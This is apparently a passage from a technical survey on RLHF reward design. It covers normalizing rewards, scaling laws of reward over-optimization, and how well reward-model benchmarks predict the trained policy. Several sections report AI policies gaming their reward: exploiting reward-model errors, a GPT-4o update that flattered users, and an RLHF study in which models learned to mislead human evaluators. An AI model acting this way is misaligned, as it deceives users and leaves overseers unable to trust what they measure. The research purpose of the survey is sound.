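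The KL penalty may explain part of the table. Standardizing and min-max rescaling are both affine at any given step, yet one run collapsed and the other did not. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 12. Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005. On the raw scale, this would correspond to 0.01 after standardizing and 0.06 after min-max rescaling. Preference As Reward also strengthens the penalty relative to the reward, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. The effect is like multiplying β by 4 near the reference score and by 22 three points above it.

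Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also improved the win rate. A larger β may therefore provide some of the benefit of Preference As Reward. Wang and colleagues' comparison at equal KL divergence is better evidence that the shape of the transform itself helps. Under GRPO, Fu and colleagues saw no collapse even with raw scores, and the transform gave only a slight gain.

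### Rewards with several components

Many runs add several rewards together, such as correctness and length. If the code normalizes only the sum, the component with the largest spread dominates, and normalization discards information. Liu and colleagues give an example with two responses, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward, the group's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both.

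Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

A = (r₁ − m₁)/s₁ + (r₂ − m₂)/s₂ + …

In the example, earning both rewards now gives an advantage of 1.41 and earning one gives 0.71. A final normalization over the batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) presents the method as a remedy for this loss of information.

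On the tool-calling task, GDPO achieved 32.81% average accuracy and 80.66% correct formatting, compared with 30.18% and 76.33% for ordinary GRPO. On mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% on the AIME competition after training with GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO avoided most of the accuracy loss that GRPO incurred while shortening the answers.

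Putting rewards on the same scale does not make them equally easy to earn. In these runs, the policy took about 100 steps to learn to stay within the length limit, and correctness fell at first. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 changed little. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

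Wang and colleagues' transform offers another way to combine rewards, by adding log probabilities. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum is the log probability that the response is good in both respects. A response with a 90% chance of being good in each respect then has an 81% chance of being good in both, while one with chances of 45% and 99% has about a 45% chance. The raw scores of both responses would add up to the same total, since a very high score on one property can make up for a poor score on the other.

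The choice of statistics matters again when later steps depend on the sign of a normalized score. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) convert a human-preference score and two checklist scores to z-scores over the batch. If a detector finds that an image exploits a known weakness of the preference model, their code removes the preference score only if it is positive. Because batch statistics do not remove per-prompt offsets, most images for a high-offset prompt have a positive score that can be removed, while those for a low-offset prompt may have none. The full recipe raised one image model's rating on a public leaderboard from 1,133 to 1,202, but that gain does not isolate the effect of the normalization.

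*ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes at three levels. It trains a policy to choose which language model should answer a question, with separate rewards for the answer, its format and the cost of the calls. It first normalizes each reward within its group, then multiplies the combined advantage by the spread of the group's total reward relative to the batch average, within limits. This partly restores the differences in spread that the first step removed, so that questions on which the sampled choices disagree count for more. Finally, it normalizes over each dataset so that none dominates the updates. The resulting advantages average zero on every dataset by construction, so only the raw rewards show progress.

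## Why a rising training reward does not show a better policy

If two runs share a reward model, a set of prompts and a definition of the logged reward, their reward curves have the same zero and unit. Even then, a higher curve does not show a better policy, because the reward model only approximates people's judgements. Reinforcement learning makes good responses more likely, but also responses that the reward model overrates.

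Over-optimization occurs when the proxy reward, the score that training optimizes, keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Detecting it requires a second standard that is not used in training, such as a stronger reward model. The score under that standard is called the gold reward.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with nearly anything users said, and withdrew it on April 28. Lambert writes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* that one of the reward signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the training run had looked good on OpenAI's metrics.

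Over-optimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task than on its training examples, so a held-out set reveals the problem. Lambert explains that an over-optimized policy also scores well on new prompts, because it has become better at producing text that the reward model scores highly. The reward on held-out prompts therefore shows the same misleading rise.

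### The scaling law of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization with the setup described earlier, in which a large gold model labels the training data for smaller proxies. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against each proxy and scored its responses with both models. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's gold reward set to zero, the gold reward followed

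R(d) = d · (α − β_fit · log d).

The coefficients α and β_fit come from fitting this formula to measured curves. β_fit describes how quickly further optimization against a particular proxy stops improving the gold reward. It fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, while α stayed nearly constant. Gao and colleagues write β_fit as β, but it is different from the KL coefficient, which an engineer chooses before a run and which was zero in most of these runs.

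The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero:

R′(d) = α − β_fit · log d − β_fit = 0, so d = exp(α/β_fit − 1).

At this distance, the formula gives a peak gold reward of β_fit · d. The gold reward returns to zero at e times this distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

With the invented coefficients α = 0.5 and β_fit = 0.2, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. Gao and colleagues found that proxy rewards eventually grow roughly linearly with d, so the table assumes a proxy reward of 0.5 · d.

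| KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 2.24 | 0.90 |
| 49 | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 6.09 | 0.00 |

A run that stops at 100 nats has five times the training reward of a run that stops at 4 nats, but only slightly more than half the gold reward. The peak in gold reward is also very sensitive to the coefficients, and lowering β_fit from 0.2 to 0.15 moves it from 20 nats to 106. An engineer cannot find the peak from the training reward alone, because estimating the coefficients requires gold rewards.

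The formula's slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it probably fails very early in a run, and the experiments covered only one kind of prompt data. Gao and colleagues tested a similar formula for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d · (α − β_fit · d), more strictly. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

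A KL penalty made the training reward more misleading in these experiments. At any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but their gold reward was no higher. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

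### Why some errors lower quality

Random errors in a reward model exaggerate progress but do not reverse it. Suppose the proxy score X̂ is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both X and Z follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score of a response with proxy score x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If both means are zero and the variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2, so half of the apparent gain is noise. But the ratio of variances is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, and this kind of selection alone cannot make quality fall.

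The gold reward did fall, so the errors must not have met these assumptions. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length has stopped helping.

An invented example shows how a rare error makes the gold score rise and then fall. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses have normally distributed proxy scores, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gold scores equal to their proxy scores. The other one in 1,000 uses a trick and has a proxy score of 6 but a gold score of −2. The closed-form solution from the first section gives the ideal policy at each KL coefficient.

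| KL coefficient | Responses using the trick | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 1.33 | 6.4% | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 19.7% | 1.98 | 0.41 |
| 0.67 | 72.5% | 4.76 | −1.04 |

At first, responses that use a trick to exploit the reward model are so rare that the improvement in ordinary responses outweighs their harm. Each reduction in the KL coefficient multiplies the trick's share of responses, because the reward model scores it far higher than ordinary responses. Eventually the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

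*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same error to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. Errors are harmful when they favour behaviour that optimization can make more common.

The decline appears in averages over many prompts and may not show on a single one. Gao and colleagues give best-of-n results for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it is an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it is an answer about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

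### Tests from 2024 to 2026

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured gold rewards on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The highest gold reward they could reach with a proxy grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

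Aouad and colleagues also prove, for an idealized setting, that the gain in true reward can grow no faster than √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly log M, increasing it further cannot raise this limit, although the proxy reward may keep climbing. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6. PPO typically needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so 12.6 is not a stopping point for PPO. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples instead of training policies, and a formula with log M in place of √(log M) fitted almost as well.

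The rise and fall is common but not universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among sampled responses, including best-of-n. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, that analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions.

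The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that policies trained with direct preference optimization and related methods also deteriorate at higher KL divergences, often within the first pass through the data. *RePO* (2025) reports that the 2022 formula accurately fits another such method when GPT-4 win rates replace gold rewards and the average implicit reward margin replaces d.

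Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during a run delays the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k stages, each with a new reward model, adds β_fit · d · log k to the final gold reward. Going from one stage to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

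GRPO runs show the same pattern when a language model judge supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each graded the policy on a separate benchmark.

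In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The reward was capped at 100%, but the cap did not prevent over-optimization. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge could not explain the divergence, since it would shift a whole curve without changing its shape. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the policy changed.

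They also tried leaving out a random part of each list of criteria at every training step. The next table gives averages over steps 400 to 600. Training reward is the score on the full list for the training task, and gold score is the stronger judge's score on the separate benchmark.

| Criteria left out | Medical training reward | Medical gold score | Science training reward | Science gold score |
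|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 28.2% | 94.8% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 97.8% | 29.2% | 96.3% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 97.6% | 30.1% | 95.7% | 57.4% |

The three medical runs rank in opposite orders by training reward and by gold score. The differences between those runs are small, but on science questions, runs less than one point apart in training reward are seven points apart in gold score.

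A policy can be over-optimized without losing an ability. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in legal reasoning and traces it to the policy learning to abstain, which changes the type of output it produces.

### Reward curves and final quality in two PPO studies

Huang and colleagues trained two over-optimized 1-billion-parameter policies that would have looked successful on a reward plot because they earned higher penalized rewards. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Anyone who read the summaries could see that the policies had stopped putting spaces between words. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

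The 1-billion-parameter reward models used for these runs agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of ordinary preference pairs, which is worse than chance. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models agreed with it on 73% and 77%. Some of the low preference rate may therefore reflect a disagreement between the reward models and GPT-3.5 that existed before reinforcement learning began.

Reward curves can also differ without a matching difference in the final policies. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing a response's score among its sentences and tokens, training all the policies against the same reward model. The paper's own method had higher training rewards and a smoother curve than the alternatives. But when a larger reward model compared the finished policies on the main dataset, the new method won 45.8% of its comparisons with SCAR, a competing method, and lost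 44.1%. On four other datasets, it won more often than it lost on three against SCAR and on two against ABC, another competitor.

Chen and colleagues conclude that raw reward values during training are hard to interpret, but their results suggest the curves still have some value. Ordinary RLHF had the lowest reward in their main comparison of training curves, and it also lost to the new method on all five datasets, by 51.1% to 39.5% on the main one. The judge came from the same model family as the training reward model, so the two may share some errors.

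Policies with nearly identical rewards can behave very differently. Suppose two responses score 1.000 and 1.001. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always produces the second. If the first response's score rises by 0.002, the best policy always produces the first instead, but the highest attainable reward changes by only 0.001. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyzes such jumps mathematically and proves that a bonus for randomness in the policy removes them. A KL penalty has a similar effect in this example. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the same change in score moves the odds in favour of the second response only from 1.02 to 0.98 times their value under the reference policy.

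### When human approval rises without correctness

Human evaluation of the final policy may not catch the reward model's mistakes, because people can make the same ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator accepts it, and what reward it receives in training. They trained one policy to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. A program received a training reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests, but it counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

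Evaluators had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes for each program. After PPO, their approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other.

Other researchers later examined the training code and found serious problems in the story task. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000, so the policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so the best way to earn reward was to argue persuasively for a guess.

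These researchers reran one version of the story task with the full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and correctness rose along with the training reward. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower, though the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming policy. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they had withheld the stories to imitate evaluators who lack time to check a long text.

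The original experiment still shows that reward and approval can rise without answers becoming more correct when neither the policy nor the reward model can check the answer. But it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a well-built training setup.

### When a reward curve is informative

Early in a run, there is good reason to expect that a rising reward reflects real improvement. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive an approximation for small changes to a policy:

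gain in human-rated quality ≈ A · √KL + B · KL, with A = √2 · Cov(J, r) / σ_r.

J is the human rating of a response, r is its score, Cov(J, r) is their covariance, and σ_r is the standard deviation of the scores. If scores and ratings are positively correlated, A is positive, and the first small step of optimization improves quality. For example, with a correlation of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1 for the ratings, A is 0.57. If we ignore the second term, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats raises the average rating by 0.18. B corrects for curvature, and a negative B means the gains are starting to level off.

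Choi and colleagues tested their predictions on summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and found them more accurate than predictions that used A alone. However, the tests went only up to 0.1 nats and mostly reweighted a fixed set of texts. When they trained a policy with direct preference optimization, the gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL divergence. The formula does not predict what happens under strong optimization. In the earlier example with the rare trick, scores and quality are also positively correlated at the start.

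Longer runs give practical reason to trust the early part of the curve. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the two judges' scores rose together for about 240 steps. Some policies are also good at the end of training. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from Huang and colleagues' best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

A falling reward curve is often more informative than a rising one. When Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with a higher learning rate, the training reward under ABC and SCAR swung widely, then fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while the KL divergence kept growing. The long decline shows that the policy was getting worse even by the reward model's measure as it moved away from the reference policy. Crossing zero has no meaning in itself. A shift toward prompts with lower offsets can also pull the curve down,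 so an engineer should rule that out before concluding that the policy got worse.

A flat curve can also indicate a fault, such as a learning rate that is too low or an error in the reward code. It can have harmless causes too, so it is worth checking whether the panel shows a normalized reward whose mean is always zero, or whether a bounded reward is already near its maximum, as in the medical runs at 98%.

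A rise in the raw score is therefore good evidence of a better policy only if the reward model and the mix of prompts stay the same, and the policy still produces responses like those on which the reward model is known to be accurate. An independent judge should also have confirmed that quality improves over that range of scores. Fu and colleagues, for example, had to measure win rates to find the score at which quality began to fall.

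## Which properties of a reward model predict the policy it trains

The most reliable way to choose between reward models is to train a policy with each one and evaluate the policies, but this takes a lot of compute. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models, and each run took two days on 16 GPUs. Testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark takes about eight minutes. Since the final training reward cannot rank reward models, engineers want a quick measurement, made before training, that predicts how good the policy will be.

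### Accuracy on a benchmark

Researchers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, the share of prompts on which it scores the better response higher. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models in this way. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of these areas, only one of four responses is correct, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

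Accuracy depends only on the order of scores within a prompt, so neither offset nor scale affects it. The sixth area of RewardBench 2 also uses the size of score gaps. Its questions have several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Part of the benchmark score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. Rescaling the scores multiplies both gaps by the same factor, so it doesn't affect this comparison either.

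Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling well, as expected, because that method uses only the ranking. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

The PPO results were different. The policy in all 17 runs started as Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

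| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately trained badly | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different lineage or different training prompts | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

In the scores Malik and colleagues list, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the trained policy's average is 0.72 across all 17 runs. Without the three deliberately bad reward models, it is −0.72, and within the group of nine it is −0.26. The benchmark can therefore be used to identify bad reward models, but not to pick the best of the good ones. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also did best of the 17 in best-of-n sampling, yet PPO with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points.

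Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last group to the mismatch between reward model and policy. Differences in reward scale may also have contributed, because the runs all used the same KL coefficient of 0.05. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the mismatched runs with a coefficient of 0.0325, but the scales of two reward models can differ by a larger factor than these two coefficients do.

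Later studies also found that the predictive power of accuracy varies with the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variance in the policies' performance, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

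*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on three benchmarks correlated only weakly, at 0.22 to 0.38, with the quality of the trained policies. On one of these benchmarks, all the accuracies lay between about 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with policy quality. A stricter score that also takes the stated reasons into account correlated at 0.947 on that benchmark. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20% to 30% of such models' correct verdicts rested on flawed critiques.

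### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Most of these studies evaluate the trained policies with automatic tests, but in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge them. They built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from 16,038 human preferences and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, then tested which of its metrics predict the quality of a trained policy.

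In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) nine times, each time using a different reward model. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The chosen response was the one that the reward model scored highest. The rejected response was the one at a randomly drawn rank by that model's scores, with the same draw used for every reward model. The nine resulting policies were then placed on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Users cast 12,190 votes over six days.

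The table lists the resulting Arena scores alongside two metrics for hard prompts. These metrics come from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues' shorter account of the same work. The rank correlation measures how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 well-known language models matched the human ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena score of the policy |
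|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

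The starting model scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models therefore brought no measurable improvement. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which on the Arena's scale means it would win about 56% of direct comparisons between them.

Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to the categories in which each reward model was weakest. Rank correlation was almost useless for predicting the Arena scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered the 20 language models best but was the least accurate on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it ranked near the bottom. A reward model's errors can average out when it ranks whole models, but training uses its scores one response at a time.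 Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also found it by comparing many metrics, which favours metrics that correlate well by chance.

The use of DPO further limits how far the result applies to online reinforcement learning. Here, a reward model affects training only through its ranking of 16 responses written in advance. Two reward models with the same ranking would produce identical training data, however different their offsets and scales. The policy also gets no scores for the new kinds of responses it learns to write, so it has less opportunity to exploit the reward model. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different properties in a reward model. Their result is good evidence about methods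 that use only the ranking of the starting policy's responses, but PPO also uses the size of the score gaps.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the size of the gaps between scores matters. The paper focuses on reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses.

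For a single prompt, the gradient of the average score is

E[(r(x, y) − r̄) · ∇ log π(y|x)],

where r̄ is the policy's average score on the prompt. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this gradient is at most s times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π(y|x), where s is the standard deviation of the scores. If the policy's likely responses all score nearly the same, the gradient is close to zero, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

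Razin and colleagues prove that when low reward variance makes the initial gradient small, the gradient cannot grow quickly, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives small. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the starting policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the proxy. It does not imply that high variance makes training fast, but *MMR1* (2025) proves that for REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement has a lower bound that grows linearly with a prompt's reward variance.

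A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it scores all the responses the policy is likely to produce in the right order but almost equally. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can still train a policy quickly if it scores one excellent response far above the rest. Razin and colleagues prove this for policies with a separate adjustable parameter for every response, a much simpler setup than a language model.

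An experiment then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. A sixth kept the gold reward's ranking but gave the responses scores that were closer together. All scores were first normalized to a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
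|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, reduced separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Across the first six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For roughly the first two passes, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner with proxies than with direct training, and could fall.

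Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses fall together across the five ordinary reward models, so comparing these models cannot show which of the two matters. The evidence for variance comes from the two perfectly accurate rewards in the last rows of the table, one of which is artificial. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses predicts poorly in either case, since it is highest for the ordinary reward model with the lowest variance.

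### Variance relative to the KL coefficient and the policy

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the reward variance by 100 without adding any information. If nothing else in the run had the same unit as the scores, the size of the reward variance would therefore be arbitrary.

One such comparison is with the KL coefficient, β. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the ideal policy gains s²/β points, or s/β standard deviations. Tripling both s and β leaves the gain in standard deviations unchanged. *Learning from Failures* (2026) also found in controlled experiments that the gain over the supervised policy tracked the reward variance divided by the regularization weight. A reported variance therefore means little without the β used in the run.

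Some training setups cancel the overall scale of the rewards, as Adam does without a KL penalty and GRPO does within each group. Low reward variance can still slow training in these setups. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) points out that if all sampled responses to a prompt score the same, the policy gradient contains no information about which was better. If the scores differ only slightly, sampling noise can hide the difference, and rescaling enlarges both by the same factor. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards did not change their results.

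Reward variance also depends on the policy. For example, a reward model might score garbled answers near 0 and fluent answers between 5.0 and 5.1. The variance is large for a weak policy that produces both kinds of answer, but almost zero for a policy that always writes fluently. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change the ratio between these two variances. The same reward model can therefore be useful early in training and nearly useless later.

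Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models and confirmed that which reward model produces the highest gold reward depends on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in training reward, but its low accuracy kept gold reward from rising as much as it did with others. Even after normalization, the policy with the steepest training reward curve was not the one with the highest gold reward.

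### Errors that help

Accuracy weights all ranking errors equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by their effect on policy gradient training. In the paper's simplest model, the logit of a response y changes at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where π(y) is the response's probability and r(y) − r̄ is its advantage, its reward minus the policy's average. The logit of a common response with a modest advantage can therefore rise faster than that of a rare response with a large one.

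Suppose a policy gives the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time, and many different poor ones otherwise, with gold rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the logit of the mediocre response rises at a rate of 0.20 · 1.42 = 0.284 and that of the best at 0.01 · 1.62 = 0.016. The policy shifts toward the mediocre response, the best one becomes rarer, and training stalls near a reward of 0.8. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response has a positive advantage, and the policy moves straight toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time.

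| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Mediocre but common response scored too low | Beneficial: can prevent stalling |
| Wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Usually benign |
| Wrong score for a response the policy almost never gives | Benign |
| Poor response scored above the best one | Harmful: can cause over-optimization |
| Poor but common response given a middling score | Harmful: can cause stalling |

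Reward errors on rare responses are harmless in short runs but not necessarily in long ones. In the previous section's example, a trick used in one response per thousand eventually dominated. The theorem covers only a limited training time T, and the starting probability it permits shrinks exponentially with T. With feature vectors of length 1 and a reward error of 2 points, the theorem guarantees at T = 1 that the policy stays within 5% of the one trained on correct rewards if the affected responses have a starting probability below about 2 in a million. At T = 2, the limit is about 1 in 10 billion.

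Partial credit can cause the same stalling. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, a reward of 0.5 for each constraint satisfied could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work.

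For learned reward models, Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a ranking error if every worse response scores below the policy's average on that prompt. If the policy's average reward is 3 and the reward model gives the better response 1 and the worse one 2, only ordinary accuracy counts an error. A second pair of metrics weights each example by how likely the policy is to produce its responses.

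Shang and colleagues tested these metrics with 13 reward models and four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, using REINFORCE leave-one-out. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it came closer to the best attainable gain. Weighting by probability did not help consistently. The rank correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. Predictions were worse when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on the policy's training prompts.

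### Which measurements survive a change of units

The table shows how an affine change affects the quantities in this section, with a a positive number.

| Quantity | Adding a constant, even a different one per prompt | Multiplying all scores by a |
|---|---|---|
| Final training reward | Changes | Changes |
| Accuracy within prompts | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged |
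| Reward variance within prompts | Unchanged | Multiplied by a² |
| Standard deviation within prompts divided by β | Unchanged | Multiplied by a, unless β is too |
| Ratio of two policies' reward variances on the same prompts | Unchanged | Unchanged |
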